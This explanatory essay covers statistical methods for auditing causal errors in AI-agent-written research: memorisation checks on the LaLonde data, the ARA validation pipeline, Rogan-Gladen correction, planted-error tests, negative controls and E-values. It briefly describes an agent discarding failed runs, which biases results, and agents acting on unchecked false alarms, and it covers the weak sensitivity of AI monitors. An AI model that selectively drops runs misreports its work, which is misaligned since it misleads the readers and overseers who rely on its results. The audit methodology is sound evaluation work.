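Simulated data can be tidier than real records, so Chou and colleagues also used the LaLonde data. These come from a randomised experiment in which a job-training programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. To turn it into an observational problem, researchers replace the experiment's control group with respondents to one of two national surveys, the PSID or the CPS. These respondents differ greatly from the trainees, so a simple comparison makes the training appear to have reduced annual earnings by $15,205 with the PSID and by $8,498 with the CPS.

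The figure of $1,794 appears in many publications, so a model might have memorised it. To check, Chou and colleagues disguised the data by resampling the rows and renaming the columns, and they shifted the trained group's earnings to change the true effect. For example, adding $1,794 to every trained person's earnings would raise the true effect to $3,588, but a model reciting from memory would still answer $1,794. When Sonnet 4.6 had the data in its prompt, its estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of shift and almost never landed close to $1,794. It was evidently using the data, though it could still have recognised the study and remembered which adjustments work.

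On 20 disguised versions of each problem, the full procedure had a median error of 19% with the CPS and 52% with the PSID. For an effect of $1,794, those errors are about $340 and $930. The looser arrangements didn't reliably keep the error below 100%, which is what an agent would get by always answering zero.

An error of 52% is still large, but in 19 of the 20 versions the critic did not certify the PSID estimate, because so few people in the survey resembled the trainees. Reporting the estimate with that warning would be much less misleading than reporting it alone.

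### Testing the script on planted problems first

oci-agent checks an analysis after running it on the real data. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, describe a system called ARA that tries to find faults beforehand. One agent proposes a study design and another attacks it until it has no objections left. ARA then invents a dataset in which the design's assumptions hold and up to three in which one of them fails. A script has to recover the known effect in the first and raise a warning in the others. Agents revise it up to 12 times before running it on the real data.

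Girshovitz and colleagues compared ARA with a single script written by Claude Opus 4.6. They tested both on 33 cases from a benchmark of real observational studies, once with an explicit question and once with a vague one.

| | Explicit: single script | Explicit: ARA | Vague: single script | Vague: ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval on the opposite side of zero from the benchmark's | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
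| No confidence interval reported | 7 | 11 | 5 | 13 |
| Average cost of a run | $0.15 | $12.83 | $0.14 | $11.94 |

ARA cost about 85 times as much as the single script and wasn't consistently more accurate. On explicit questions, ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones, with an average scaled error of 30% compared with 39% for the script. On vague questions, the script's estimates were closer. The one reversed result is too little evidence that ARA prevents such errors.

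ARA failed in a different way. It often warned that the data lacked something the design needed, such as an instrument or an important control variable, or it described the result as an association instead of an effect. The benchmark counts a withheld interval as a failure, although withholding it may be right if the data can't support the claim. But ARA's final script failed outright in 9 of the 33 explicit cases and 11 of the vague ones, so broken code probably explains many of the missing intervals.

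Girshovitz and colleagues say that experts still need to check ARA's warnings. Until they do, the warnings' sensitivity and specificity are unknown, and an increase in warnings could mean that ARA is catching more real problems or raising more false alarms. CausalDS, the exam that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, would be a good way to measure both.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain an error, and an AI auditor has the sensitivity and specificity implied by Luo and colleagues' results.

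| | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 34 | 234 | 13% |
| Paper, logs and code | 79 | 144 | 35% |

Even with the full record, almost two thirds of the flags are false alarms. Trained ROBINS-I reviewers in the study described earlier took an average of 36 minutes per paper. At that rate, checking the 223 flagged papers by hand would take about 134 hours, including about 86 on sound papers, while checking all 1,000 would take 600 hours. With the paper alone, a flag adds very little information, because 10% of the papers were flawed to begin with.

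False alarms do more damage if an agent acts on them without a person checking. An agent mistakenly warned about confounding may add a control variable, and if that variable is a collider, adding it introduces an error into a sound paper. An agent that drops every flagged result can also distort the literature. If the reviewer flags surprising findings more readily, the surviving papers will agree with accepted opinion more than the evidence does.

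### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spot

The calculation above also assumes that the auditor is equally good at finding all the errors. An auditor built on the same model as the author may make the same wrong assumptions about what causes what. Suppose 60 of the 100 flawed papers rest on a mistaken assumption that the auditor shares, so it finds none of them. If it finds 79% of the other 40, it catches about 32 papers instead of 79. A test with planted errors might not reveal this, because whoever planted them knew they were errors.

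In ARA, for example, the design agent and its reviewer are both versions of GPT-5.2, and the agents that write, audit and repair the script all use Claude Opus 4.6. The invented datasets are based on the study design. If the design omits the effects of severity on treatment and recovery, the test data may omit them too, and a confounded script can pass every test.

Liu and colleagues propose that journals shouldn't treat agreement between agents that share a model or training data as independent confirmation. Another company's model may help, but it learns from much of the same published research and could repeat its mistakes. A reviewer with access to a source the author didn't use, such as council records for the congestion-charge study, has a better chance of finding an omitted cause.

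Researchers could collect errors that several models made in their own work, have people confirm them, and test whether each model is worse at finding its own. *Tampered ML* leaves this question open because the flaws it used were all planted.

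## Calculating an error rate from an audit

If a reviewer flags 40% of the papers in an audit, the share that actually have errors could be higher or lower. To calculate an error rate from the flags, auditors need a defined population, a random sample from it, and good estimates of the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

### Choosing which papers to count

Suppose an agent starts 3,000 runs, finishes 1,000 papers and gets 342 of them published. An audit of all the runs would measure how often the agent makes errors, including in work it abandoned. An audit of the finished papers would measure the error rate in what the agent's owner receives, and an audit of the published papers would measure the rate in what readers see. Auditors should sample at random from a complete list of whichever population they choose.

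Published papers are the easiest to obtain, but they can misrepresent the agent's work. Suppose 30% of the finished papers are flawed and 20% have striking results, and the two are unrelated. Journals prefer sound papers and papers with striking results.

| Type of paper | Finished | Chance of publication | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and striking | 140 | 90% | 126 |
| Sound and unremarkable | 560 | 30% | 168 |
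| Flawed and striking | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Flawed and unremarkable | 240 | 5% | 12 |

Only 48 of the 342 published papers (14%) are flawed, which is less than half the agent's true rate. Publication is a collider here, as in the earlier example of rigour and novelty. Among the published papers, 22% of the striking ones are flawed, compared with 7% of the others, although the rate was 30% for both before journals selected which papers to publish. Readers have reason to be more wary of the striking papers, but an auditor who concluded that pursuing striking results makes the agent careless would be mistaking collider bias for a causal effect.

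### From flagged papers to flawed papers

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests that works equally well for imperfect reviewers. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the flags into two groups, the flawed papers that the reviewer catches and the sound papers that the reviewer wrongly flags:

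flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence, the true share of flawed papers, gives:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 40% of the papers. The estimated prevalence of flawed papers is 0.25 / 0.65, or about 38%. In 1,000 papers, about 385 would be flawed and 615 sound. The reviewer would flag about 308 of the flawed papers and 92 of the sound ones.

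The corrected figure is close to the raw one only because the 77 missed errors nearly cancel the 92 false alarms. If the same reviewer had flagged 20% of the papers, the corrected figure would be 8%, and if 60%, it would be 69%. For this reviewer, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is below about 43% and too low when it is above.

With a specificity of 0.70, the reviewer flags 30% of sound papers, so an audit would produce a flagged share of 30% even if no paper contained an error, whatever the sensitivity. If the reviewer flagged only 25%, the formula would give a negative prevalence. Chance could explain that in a small audit. Otherwise, as Edwards and colleagues point out, the assumed sensitivity and specificity can't both be right for these papers.

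The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. When Luo and colleagues' AI auditor reads only the paper, the denominator is 0.34 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.08. If that auditor flagged 28% of papers, the estimated prevalence would be 25%, and if it flagged 30%, the estimate would be 50%. With the logs and code, the denominator rises to 0.63, and the same two-point change in the percentage flagged moves the estimate by only about three points.

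The correction is also no use when a reviewer flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, describes a batch where this happened. A rate near zero from a reviewer with low sensitivity is very weak evidence about the true rate.

### The margin of error

Auditors have to estimate sensitivity and specificity too, usually from a separate set of papers whose status they know. Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. With F for the flagged share, P for the estimated prevalence, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is:

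Var(P) = [F(1 − F)/n + P² Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − P)² Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of papers in the audit, and *m* and *r* are the numbers of flawed and sound papers in the separate set. If the audit covers 200 papers and the separate set has 100 of each, the standard error in the 38% example is 6.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 52%. The interval for the flagged share alone, 33% to 47%, is about half as wide, so reporting only that share would make the audit look much more precise than it was.

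A small validation set can account for most of the uncertainty in a corrected error rate. Edwards and colleagues use a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance came from the estimate of specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. When errors are rare, auditors should therefore put most of their effort into measuring false alarms on sound papers.

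Experts who have time to check 200 papers could instead judge a random sample of 200 themselves, without the AI reviewer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the same number of human judgements for each. By their formula, if the AI's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected AI estimate to be more precise than the experts' own, even if the AI reviews an unlimited number of papers. None of the seven AI judges they tested on a chatbot benchmark was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

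### Why planted errors may give the wrong sensitivity

The correction works only if the reviewer performs as well on the audited papers as on the papers used to measure sensitivity and specificity. The two sets can have different shares of flawed papers, so a test in which half the papers are flawed can be used for a population where 10% are. But the errors need to be about equally hard to find in both sets.

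The person who plants errors for an audit decides how hard they are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which was a deletion. One deletion removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all its measures, which left open the possibility of selective reporting.

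The detection rate also varies by field. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, given a structured reviewing procedure, caught 61% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant.

Planted errors can leave clues that natural ones don't. Human raters in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) judged that 34% of 50 planted contradictions didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes errors such as changing a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 in the abstract while the results still give 2.25. A reviewer can catch that by comparing the two passages. A researcher who doesn't realise that a comparison is confounded will usually write an internally consistent paper.

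The mix of errors in a test can matter as much as their difficulty. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrongly adjusted variables but only 30% of hidden selection errors. A test with equal numbers of each gives a sensitivity of 60%. If four fifths of naturally occurring errors are hidden selection errors and the rest are wrongly adjusted variables, the real sensitivity is 42%. If the reviewer flags 25% of papers and has a specificity of 85%, the estimated prevalence of errors is 22% using the test sensitivity and 37% using the real one.

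Litvak suggests estimating the natural mix of errors from those AI reviewers find, giving more weight to the kinds they usually miss. But weighting cannot account for a kind of error that every reviewer misses.

A better approach is to have experts check some of the audited papers, including ones the reviewer passed. Suppose the reviewer flags 80 of 200 papers. Experts examine 40 flagged papers at random and find errors in 30, then examine 40 of the other 120 and find errors in six. The estimate is:

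80 × 30/40 + 120 × 6/40 = 60 + 18 = 78 flawed papers, or 39%

This estimate doesn't require planted errors. It also implies a sensitivity of 77% (60 of 78) for natural errors. The experts may miss errors too, so they should have the traces and any outside sources they need. Planted errors are still useful for testing the experts.

### Papers from the same system

The margins of error above are calculated as if every paper were independent. But if a system tends to adjust for colliders, auditors learn less from its tenth paper than from its first. The formula for studies with shared errors, from the discussion of alignment research, also applies to audits.

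If an audit covers 200 papers, ten from each of 20 systems, and verdicts on papers from the same system have a correlation of 0.3, each group of ten is equivalent to 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 2.7 independent papers, and the audit to about 54. In the 38% example, with the same validation set, the confidence interval would widen to roughly 17% to 60%.

| Design | Total papers | Equivalent independent papers |
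|---|---|---|
| 10 systems, 20 papers each | 200 | 30 |
| 20 systems, 10 papers each | 200 | 54 |
| 100 systems, 2 papers each | 200 | 154 |
| 20 systems, 100 papers each | 2,000 | 65 |

Auditing more systems helps far more than auditing more papers from the same systems. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and it implies large differences between systems. If the average share of papers flagged were 40%, the share would vary across systems with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Auditors can estimate the correlation from their own results.

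This adjustment applies when the 20 systems represent a larger population of systems. If the auditors want only the average rate for these 20, differences between the systems are part of what they are measuring, and ten randomly chosen papers from each system provide more information than the table indicates.

Auditors can also account for grouping by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. It applied the Rogan–Gladen correction and calculated the corrected estimate's uncertainty by resampling the 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping all the pairs from a paper together and redrawing the sensitivity and specificity each time. An audit of many AI systems could resample whole systems in the same way.

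### Comparing AI with human researchers

In a fair comparison, AI systems and human researchers work on the same questions and data, and assessors use the same audit form without knowing who wrote each paper. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) describes a study that met some of these conditions. Ten experts rated 20 papers without knowing their source, and the researchers removed the fonts and layouts from the human papers. But the five AI papers all concerned one eye-disease task, while the 15 human papers came from three conferences and were chosen partly for their high citation counts. A difference in ratings could therefore reflect the topics or the selection of highly cited human papers.

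Even with names removed, assessors may recognise whether a person or an AI wrote a paper. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones. The two AI reviewers identified all of them. People did worse in several studies covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), including one where university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Auditors should ask assessors to guess the author after completing each form, then check whether the verdicts differ when the guess is right. They could also have one person extract the claim, sample and adjustment set into plain notes for someone else to judge.

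The main comparison should also use only the kinds of records available for both sets of papers. An AI system may leave a full trace, while a human team may leave only a paper and a script. If assessors read the traces, they will find more of the AI's discarded runs, which will make the human papers look better by comparison. Assessors should audit the traces separately.

Even then, the reviewer may find errors more easily in one group's papers. Suppose 30% of human papers and 35% of AI papers are flawed. The reviewer has a specificity of 0.9 for both groups, but a sensitivity of 0.8 for human papers and 0.6 for AI papers, perhaps because the AI papers are more polished.

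| | True rate | Flagged | Corrected with the human-paper sensitivity | Corrected with each group's own sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 30% | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| AI papers | 35% | 27.5% | 25% | 35% |

If the auditors use the human-paper sensitivity for both groups, the AI papers look five points better when they are five points worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. When AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions, they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Using one model's accuracy figures for both could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Auditors comparing AI papers with human papers therefore need a validation set for each group.

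### Checking whether an error changes the conclusion

To estimate the changed-conclusion rate, auditors who have the data can rerun each flawed analysis with a defensible adjustment set. They should write down the set before seeing the new result. In the patient example, adjusting for severity would reverse the conclusion. If several defensible sets give different answers, the auditors should record the paper as unresolved.

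When the confounder isn't in the data, a negative control may reveal its influence. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires a negative-control outcome to be one that the exposure can't affect but that is open to the same bias as the real outcome. In the patient example, doctors' notes might record how much pain each patient was in on arrival. The treatment can't have changed that pain, but severity would have affected it. If the treated patients were in more pain before their first dose, the two groups were probably different from the start.

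The second condition is easy to overlook. In the congestion-charge example, new, cleaner buses reduced asthma and the charge had no effect. An auditor might check admissions for broken arms, which the charge shouldn't affect. Finding no effect would be falsely reassuring, because cleaner buses don't prevent broken arms either. Asthma admissions in a distant town would be a better control if the council's new buses also served that town and the charge didn't alter its traffic.

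Negative controls can also detect selection bias. When the agent discarded method A's failed runs, the remaining A runs all had easy starting points. An auditor could compare the two methods' scores before the first training step, when neither method has had any effect. If starting points were randomly assigned, a large gap between the remaining runs of the two methods would suggest selection bias.

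Neither result is conclusive. Bots and colleagues warn that a control can show no association because the sample is too small or two biases cancel out. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, adds that an association may come from a different bias, such as collider adjustment, so it doesn't prove that the main result is confounded. Readers often can't judge these possibilities because researchers don't explain why the control should share the main analysis's bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% gave this explanation.

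### E-values for unmeasured confounders

If no suitable control exists, auditors can ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away the observed association. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced the E-value for this purpose in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It is the smallest risk ratio that the confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, after adjustment for the measured variables.

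VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, start from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. If it is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*, it can inflate the risk ratio by at most ab/(a + b − 1). To find the E-value, set *a* and *b* both equal to E and the bias equal to the observed risk ratio, RR:

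E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. If a confounder makes the outcome 3.41 times as likely and is present in all the exposed people but only 29% of the unexposed, the exposed group's risk is 3.41 times the baseline and the unexposed group's is 0.29 × 3.41 + 0.71 ≈ 1.7 times the baseline. The risk ratio is then about 2, even though the exposure has no effect.

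If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. In the patient example, 50% of treated patients and 70% of untreated patients recovered, so the inverse ratio is 1.4 and the E-value is 2.15. Severe illness was four times as common among treated patients, and mild cases recovered at 2.25 to 2.67 times the rate of severe ones. Both ratios exceed the E-value, so severity was strong enough to explain the apparent harm.

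VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Two studies might both find a risk ratio of 1.18, one with an interval starting at 1.04 and the other at 1.12. The E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49, so it would take stronger confounding to explain away the second result.

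The main criticism is that an E-value is only the risk ratio in another form and contains no information about the confounders that exist. Sjölander and Greenland, in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show how misleading this can be, using records of about 288,000 Swedish cancer patients. They studied whether users of certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis, and treated 14 measured variables as the complete set of confounders. The risk ratio was 1.24 without adjustment and 1.15 with full adjustment, a bias of about 7%. The E-value of the unadjusted result was 1.79. The 14 confounders together had far greater strengths, 9.93 with the exposure and 261 with the outcome, but still explained only part of the association.

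Those strengths are so large because they come from comparing the most extreme combinations of all 14 variables, which very few patients have. Someone who thinks of confounders one at a time may find 1.79 reassuring even though the combined confounders are much stronger, but knowing the combined strengths may lead someone to wrongly dismiss a result that is nearly right.

VanderWeele and colleagues accept that the E-value adds no new information, but point out that a p-value can also often be worked out from the estimate and its interval. Few people can look at a risk ratio and say how much confounding would cancel it. They also argue that researchers who know several strong confounders are missing should probably look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland disagree, since the bias in their example was small even though the confounders were very strong. Both sides accept the E-value as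 a useful check when there is one known, unmeasured confounder.

The E-value suits an audit that requires the auditor to name the missing variable, since the auditor can compare the E-value with that variable's effects in other studies or with the effects of similar variables in the dataset. An E-value that an agent adds automatically to every paper is much less useful. According to Sjölander and Greenland, a review by Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found nearly the same median E-value where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results (1.82) as where they thought it was likely (1.88). E-values also don't address collider adjustment or selection.

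Some verdicts will remain unknown after all these checks, so the auditors should report a range. Suppose experts confirm errors in 60 of 200 papers. Correcting the error changes the main conclusion in 15 papers and leaves it intact in 30, and nobody can tell for the other 15. The share of all papers whose main conclusion changes is then between 7.5% and 15%, before allowing for sampling error and for any flawed papers that the experts missed.
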